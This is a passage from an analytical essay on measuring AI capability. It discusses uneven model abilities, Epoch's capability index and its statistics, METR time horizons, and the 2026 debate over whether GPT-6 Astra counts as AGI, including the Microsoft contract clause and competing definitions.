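R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* gives more examples. A version of Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In February 2026 a tester asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 of them wrongly said to walk, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

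Such examples need some caution because they go out of date quickly. One complaint in the forum post against intelligence graphs was that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269, but a commenter soon reported that OpenAI's o3 could do it. Lists of this kind also tend to mix systems. If one model wins at mathematics and another fails to read a clock, that doesn't show that either has a jagged profile.

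The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes Karpathy's partial explanation for the unevenness. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, works best when a computer can check the answers, as it can for much mathematics and programming. It works less well for writing or business advice, where success is hard to measure. If he is right, the order in which models gain abilities depends partly on how easy the answers are to check, which has little to do with how much intelligence the same tasks take in a person.

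Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment they ran with others. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an AI agent, a model that can work on its own for long periods. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference.

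The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research.

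Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed, although repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. METR's findings from November, which used a different method, support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful.

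The division between checkable and open-ended work doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Programmers can test much of that code automatically, yet the agents succeeded least often at writing it.

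In the same year, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) mentions new results from an OpenAI system that came with proofs others could check independently. This fits Karpathy's explanation, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Still, finding such a proof isn't narrow or routine work. A checker can verify a finished proof but can't show a mathematician which approach to an unsolved problem is worth months of effort, so the search looks quite open-ended until the last step.

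The proofs make a human-like stage harder to believe in, because no person settles questions that defeated generations of mathematicians but can't tell when a research paper isn't good enough to submit. They also show that AI can be far ahead of nearly everyone in at least one demanding field without being ahead in all of them. They don't help to rank AI and people on one scale, because the further apart a system's best and worst abilities are, the more its rank depends on how those abilities are weighted.

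We don't yet know whether the low points will rise above the human level. At OpenAI, the agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. These are large gains in seven months, but these tasks would take a person hours, while Kirgis and colleagues set questions that had taken researchers months. They plan to repeat their experiment with newer models. If one of those models produced a paper that the original researchers would accept, that would be much better evidence that the gap is closing.

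## Capability indexes: one number for each AI model

AI companies publish scores on dozens of benchmarks whenever they release a model, so there is plenty of data on how far AI's uneven abilities rise together. But the scores are hard to compare across years, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years or even months, and an old model and a new one may have no benchmarks in common. A capability index makes them comparable by calculating one number for each model from whichever benchmark scores it has.

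The best-known one is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from about forty benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming.

### How Epoch calculates the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which expresses how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model's expected score depends on the gap between C and D:

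expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

This is a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near 0% for much weaker models and near 100% for much stronger ones. Psychologists use nearly the same formula to score modern tests of human ability.

Epoch fixes the units by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1.

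| Capability | s × (C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | −2 | 12% |
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | −1 | 27% |
| 140 | 0 | 50% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 1 | 73% |
| 160 | 2 | 88% |
| 170 | 3 | 95% |

The 20 points of capability between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 raise the score by 46 percentage points, but the next 20 raise it by only 22. On a benchmark with the same difficulty and a slope of 0.3, the two models would score about 5% and 95%. That benchmark would distinguish them very well but be nearly useless for comparing GPT-5 with anything better.

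The same formula can link models that have no benchmark in common. Say an old model scores 50% on the benchmark in the table, which puts it at 140. A newer model scores 88%, which puts it at 160. The newer model also scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, so that benchmark must have a difficulty of 170. If the latest model scores 73% on the harder benchmark, it is at 180, or 40 points above the old model.

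Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores come closest to the observed ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible combinations. Because the program estimates everything at once, a model's index can change slightly when new results for other models come in.

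The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty leaves every expected score the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Whoever builds the index therefore has to fix two values, much as the Celsius scale traditionally fixed the freezing and boiling points of water. The 2025 paper instead fixed the slope and difficulty of one benchmark, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. The present numbers don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because that percentage depends on which values were fixed.

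People chose the tasks, but the units are not based on human performance. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. This choice has much of the same effect as explicit weights in an ordinary average. If Epoch added ten programming benchmarks, models that are especially good at programming would probably rise. Epoch also requires a model to have scores on at least four benchmarks, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index however good it is in its own field.

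A more basic choice is to give each model only one capability. Under the formula, a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. This assumption lets the index rank all models in a single order. If one model does better at programming and another at vision, the formula has to treat one of those results as an error. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities. They used one because it was the simplest method to try.

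They also looked at the errors and found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Newer models show similar differences on the separate indexes Epoch now publishes for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trails it in software engineering by 164 to 167. The overall lead would not help someone choosing a model to write software.

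### Evidence for a single dimension

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that does well in one subject therefore tends to do well in others.

Other researchers have looked for a general factor in AI models' scores, as Spearman did with schoolchildren's marks. According to Krakauer, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 that such a factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Scores on each benchmark correlated with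 the factor at more than 0.76.

Both figures exceed the usual 40 to 60% for people. On this evidence, a single number describes AI models at least as well as an IQ score describes a person. Ilić and Gignac were cautious about calling the factor intelligence and preferred "artificial general achievement", because the scores seemed to measure learned knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

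### Evidence for more than one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes what remained after its author removed the general component from the data behind the index. The general component accounted for about half of the variance, less than in the other studies. The next component was on the border of statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so the author named the component "Claudiness".

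The same article offers two explanations for the general component. One underlying ability may govern performance on every task, so that improving it improves the whole model. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Either would produce much the same benchmark scores, just as Thomson's many small abilities could produce the same correlations as Spearman's single one. Claudiness is slight evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the abilities are separate, each will improve only while developers pay to improve it.

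Putting people on the same scale as AI models is harder still. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single number for each test-taker can't account for both patterns. Researchers who added human baselines to a version of the index in 2026 had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

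They then replaced the single number with four separate ones for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks, and older question-answering tests. In August 2026, the best models scored above every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They were about level with skilled generalists on long computer tasks, and probably above the average person but below experts on abstract puzzles.

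The version with four numbers predicted scores the researchers had held back much better than the single index did. This is good evidence for more than one dimension, but weaker evidence for exactly four. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, so the researchers had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

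Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models can also fail at different parts of the same task. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and loses marks for opening a box that can't contain one. Eleven people found it hardest to remember their earlier moves, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when given a list of those moves. The models always had the list, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Adding text that contained no new information raised GPT-5's average score from 0.63 to 0.99. So a low score on the picture version would suggest poor memory in a person, but trouble using the picture in GPT-5.

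### Krakauer's claim that the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argued in April 2026 that AI models are becoming less alike in their strengths. He grouped models into four periods and calculated the share of the variance in benchmark scores that the first component explained in each period. The four benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

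| Period | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He links the fall from 92% to 64% to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had previously improved their models mainly by making them bigger, which helped with everything at once. Reasoning helps more with mathematics than with recalling facts.

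The explanation is plausible, but the last figure, 64%, rests on only four models. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, because so few scores nearly always correlate somewhat by chance. We therefore can't tell from the 64% how strong the general factor was. Krakauer accepts that his data can't confirm a second factor. When he added the models one by one to a single pool, the first component stayed above 90%.

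The benchmarks may also have become too easy for the leading models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, the general knowledge test that Krakauer used. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors. When nearly every model is close to the ceiling, the remaining differences are largely due to chance, and chance differences on one test don't correlate with differences on another.

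Krakauer's second argument uses the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. After he removed the general factor, most of the correlations between the benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But algebra nearly guarantees this result. If five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, what remains of each model's scores must roughly cancel out, so the average correlation will be about −0.25 even if the remainders are random noise.

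Scores in competition mathematics remained positively correlated with those in graduate-level science, and scores in school arithmetic with those in programming. These pairings suggest some real specialisation, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Why correlated scores can mislead

A general factor can also look strong simply because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose four models come out in one year. Their scores on two tests are 20 and 20, 20 and 40, 40 and 20, and 40 and 40, so a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other. The next year, four better models score 60 and 60, 60 and 80, 80 and 60, and 80 and 80. The correlation is zero within each year but 0.8 across all eight models, so the first component explains 90% of the variance in their scores.

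Epoch mentions this problem in its data. Some of its benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released so far apart in the same order. Krakauer tried to correct for this by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark's scores. In his data on 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The general trend accounts for some of the correlation but not most of it. Models that were unusually good for their date on one test tended to be good for their date on the others too.

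Some of what is left may reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for a model's number of parameters. His statistical model, which treats size and ability separately, predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a method that doesn't. Shalizi's general factor for cars was likewise mostly a measure of car size. Size can explain why one model beats another at many tasks, but a factor that mostly measures size is little help to someone who wants to know what a model can do.

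Developers also train their models on much of the same text from the internet, which could give different models similar strengths. And they know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch. If a developer works on mathematics, programming and science because all three have well-known tests, its models will improve at all three, even if progress in one does nothing for the others. This doesn't happen when psychologists test schoolchildren, because the children were not designed to do well on the tests.

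Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks and may publish only flattering results, so it runs some tests itself and collects others from independent sites. It also sees some evidence that developers of models with downloadable weights optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leading models than they are.

These problems mainly affect comparisons between close scores, such as 166 and 164. They matter little when the models are generations apart, because the newer one usually scores higher on every test.

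### Whether the steps are equal

People also use the index to judge whether AI is improving faster than before, which requires equal steps between scores as well as a correct ranking. Epoch describes its scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither this index nor any other measure of AI has equal steps in that sense.

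His argument begins with the logistic curve, which determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. Statisticians have other S-shaped curves that can fit benchmark data about equally well. On the logistic curve, rising from 95% to 99% on a single benchmark takes 1.7 times as much capability as rising from 50% to 73%. On an S-curve based on the bell curve, it takes 1.1 times as much, and on a common lopsided S-curve, only 0.7 times as much. All three curves put the models in the same order.

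Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since changing the curve would alter the small gaps without changing the broad trend. He is more worried that people keep designing new benchmarks to suit the latest models. If newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. Epoch's formula gives each benchmark its own slope to allow for this. But the correction works only if the benchmarks' curves all have exactly the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched, and Lewis finds that they don't. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models.

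Lewis applies this to 2024, when the index seems to start rising faster. Reasoning models arrived that year, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He thinks the change in benchmarks could have caused the apparent acceleration, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

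If researchers found benchmarks that all had the same slope, equal steps on the index would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. The index would then be a proper interval scale for answering benchmark questions, but someone would still have to show that equal steps in answering questions about mathematics are equal steps in mathematical ability.

Early thermometers had a similar problem. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that agree at two temperatures disagree slightly at others, and comparing them doesn't reveal which one's degrees are equal in size. Physicists solved this with thermodynamics, which defines temperature without reference to any particular liquid. Lewis suggests that measuring AI capability may need a theory that does the same for intelligence, and nobody has one. Until someone does, a straight line on Epoch's chart shows steady progress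 on Epoch's scale. If the line gets steeper, the change is worth investigating, but it can't prove that capability itself has sped up.

### Hours of human work as the unit

METR, by contrast, measures models in a familiar unit, time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks and times those who succeed.

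METR's calculation is similar to Epoch's. METR fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of a task's length in place of a benchmark's difficulty. If a model has a horizon of two hours and its curve has a slope of 1 for every doubling of task length, its predicted success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 27% on four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 80%, is 46 minutes.

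AI agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

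Two hours of an expert's work means something on its own, unlike an index value of 150. Hours also have a true zero, so one horizon can meaningfully be called twice another. The human standard is explicit too, but it depends on which people METR employs. They start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. On some tasks that came from maintaining METR's own software, METR's staff were about ten times faster than the outside professionals.

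A horizon twice as long still doesn't mean twice the capability. Lewis points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, this one update would have added more capability than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

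The two scales mostly give the same information in different units. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. When Epoch launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to a sixteenfold increase in the horizon. Progress looks fairly steady on a chart of the index but accelerates sharply on a chart of hours, mostly because of the choice of axis.

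METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that horizons in different domains differ by orders of magnitude. A model with a horizon of ten hours in programming might have a horizon of a few minutes in another kind of work, so no single number of hours describes the model as a whole.

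The estimates are imprecise even within programming. METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at just under five hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Timothy Lee reported that the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker, who remembered the Opus 4.6 estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to something like 8 or 20.

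The choice of curve also matters. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. This is because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task. Better results on easy tasks can therefore lower a model's horizon. Lewis describes a test in which someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at all the short tasks it had failed, and its horizon fell by about 25%.

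The scale also cannot measure the upper limit of a model that can do METR's longest tasks. In early 2026 METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and in May it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. Lee adds that work lasting weeks rarely comes with fixed instructions and an answer that a computer can check, so tests that kept those features would become less like real work as they got longer.

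### Equal index scores and unequal work

Epoch's staff tested AI models on tasks chosen from their own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with an average of 65%. This agreed well with the index, on which the two models were two points apart.

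New versions of both models followed, and tests of professional work ranked them differently. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, but called it bad at software engineering. They deliberately chose fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate.

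Epoch's own work produced the opposite order in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. A benchmark with fixed answers can easily fail to detect these weaknesses.

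The tasks came from one research organisation, and its staff did the grading, so another employer might find a smaller gap or the reverse order. But 17 points is a large difference for two models with nearly the same index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, like the one in the worked example, a model scoring 65% would need about 9 more index points to score 82%. That is nearly half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

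## The 2026 dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

GPT-6 Astra also started an argument about whether AI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reported that Brockman, the company's president, considered it AGI. A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on X. The AGI Society, which promotes AGI research, pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold.

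In his post, quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, Huang also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were coming. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that Huang had declared AGI before and had recently called the term effectively meaningless. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* quotes Marcus calling the declaration "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

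Brockman was more careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is a forecast about when people will start calling a model AGI. It may well be right, but it can't show that Astra is AGI, because it would also be right if Astra fell short and the next model succeeded.

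### From a research banner to a business term

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on new technologies and international security. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do work in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. Few people noticed the phrase. In the early 2000s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, and Shane Legg, later co-author of the universal formula, independently suggested the same phrase.

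At first, the term "AGI" identified a small group of researchers who thought the field had become too modest. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel recalling that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines seemed "a nutcase". These researchers expected machines to surpass people, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". They saw AGI as a kind of machine to build and cared little about the exact day someone finished one.

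OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which made it a question about jobs rather than minds. Fletcher and Khan quote Google DeepMind's definition, AI at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks", and a Microsoft description of AGI as matching human performance at all tasks. A program that did all office work very well but could not control a robot might satisfy Google DeepMind's definition. It would fail Microsoft's, and whether it satisfied OpenAI's would depend on how much of the economy's valuable work is physical.

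Nobody has shown that Astra meets the charter's definition. It can operate a computer, but economically valuable work also includes nursing and building. OpenAI reported success rates of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, and 41.4% on another test, AutomationBench. These figures don't establish that Astra outperforms people even at computer work, because they don't measure how well people would do on the same tests.

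### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a large amount of money depended on the term "AGI". Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare this too early.

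In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so it is unclear how this threshold fitted with OpenAI's right to decide whether AGI had been achieved.

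A profit threshold doesn't measure general intelligence. The iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, and a generally intelligent system that its makers gave away would earn nothing. The threshold is also less precise than it sounds. It requires only that a system be able to generate $100 billion, so someone would have to forecast profits that the system has yet to earn. Fletcher and Khan also ask whether the AI would have to create the profit itself.

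OpenAI announced new terms with Microsoft in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. A panel can settle a dispute without a sharp definition, as courts do, but it can only decide the cases brought to it, and no case was publicly brought to this one.

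The clause is now gone. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Brockman's remarks about AGI four months after the new terms were published had no effect on Microsoft's rights. Under the October terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel and could have ended Microsoft's research rights early.

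The contract gave each side a reason to prefer a different meaning of "AGI", and other people had their own reasons. Elon Musk, for example, was suing OpenAI when he claimed in a 2024 court filing that GPT-4 and two related models were already a form of AGI. The two companies tried using a private decision, a profit figure and a panel to determine whether AGI had been reached, then removed the word from the contract. This is good evidence that the term was too imprecise for a contract, but weaker evidence that it is too imprecise for science, where researchers can disagree about its meaning without putting a licence at risk.

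### Levels instead of a threshold

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single threshold with a grid of performance and breadth, where breadth is either narrow or general.

| Performance | Standard | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
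| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish | None |

The grid gives only a partial order, because it doesn't rank Stockfish, which is superhuman but narrow, against ChatGPT, which is general but weak. It also makes some arguments easier to resolve. Two people who disagree about whether ChatGPT was AGI in 2023 may agree about where it belongs on the grid, and then they disagree only about the level at which AGI begins.

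To reach a general level, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. A system that beat 99% of skilled adults at 45% of tasks, but did worse than half of them at the rest, would be extremely useful and still be rated "emerging". It would become "competent" if it improved on a few more tasks, or if someone split one of its best tasks into several. Fletcher and Khan make the related complaint that the scheme doesn't settle which tasks count.

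### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the hierarchy that most psychologists use for human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

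| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

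Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 90% if only the first four abilities counted, but 44% if storing long-term memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally. No choice of weights puts GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 does at least as well on all ten abilities. The data therefore show that GPT-5 is the better model, but not how far it is from AGI.

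Adding the scores is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own comparison of a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits it. On that view, a system that can't store memories should score close to zero however well it reads. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

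A score of 100% requires mastery of everything on the paper's list, which goes well beyond having a degree, so many well-educated adults would probably fall short. Scoring also involves judgement. The paper specifies tasks, but people grade systems on them using the best tests available, so two careful graders could give the same model different scores.

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) objects to applying this theory to language models at all. Psychologists derived its categories from differences between people, who have small working memories and gradually forget. A language model processes a long text in parallel and can look back at any part of it. Reddy compares testing a language model on human scales to testing a database's memory with recall tests.

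Reddy complains that a rigid marking scheme expecting the single word "Paris" gives no credit for "The capital of France is Paris" followed by some history. Better marking would easily fix that. Reddy's objection to the categories is more serious, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they want to know whether a machine can do what an educated person can do, and that a list of human abilities suits that purpose however the machine works internally. This reply justifies using the list better than it justifies treating the ten items as equal parts of a machine's intelligence.

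### Ten tasks and many older tests

In 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, listed ten tasks for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they regarded success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system is general. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game, writing a large program without bugs and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus said in September that Astra managed one or two of the ten.

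Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Only seven tasks remain without them, so a system has to do at least one of the three to reach eight. Hardly any human could pass. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the standard at the level of a well-educated adult, so he has endorsed two very different standards. Either could be useful, but a system could meet one and fail the other for years.

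The AGI Society compared Astra with a longer list of proposed tests and concluded that researchers have no generally accepted test. Some of the tests require the machine to have a body. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot student test, it must attend a university and earn a degree. Computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test concerns whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do.

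The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. This is a little inconsistent, because the AGI Society warns against crediting one model with another's achievements. Its example is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, for which OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution that month. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. If the proof holds up, the stronger model, not Astra, deserves the credit for finding it.

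### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measured

OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the game-like successor to Chollet's puzzles. The player gets no instructions and must work out each game's goal and rules by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the test, reports a second score of 62.7%. The difference comes mostly from the harness, the software around a model that determines what it can remember and which tools it can use.

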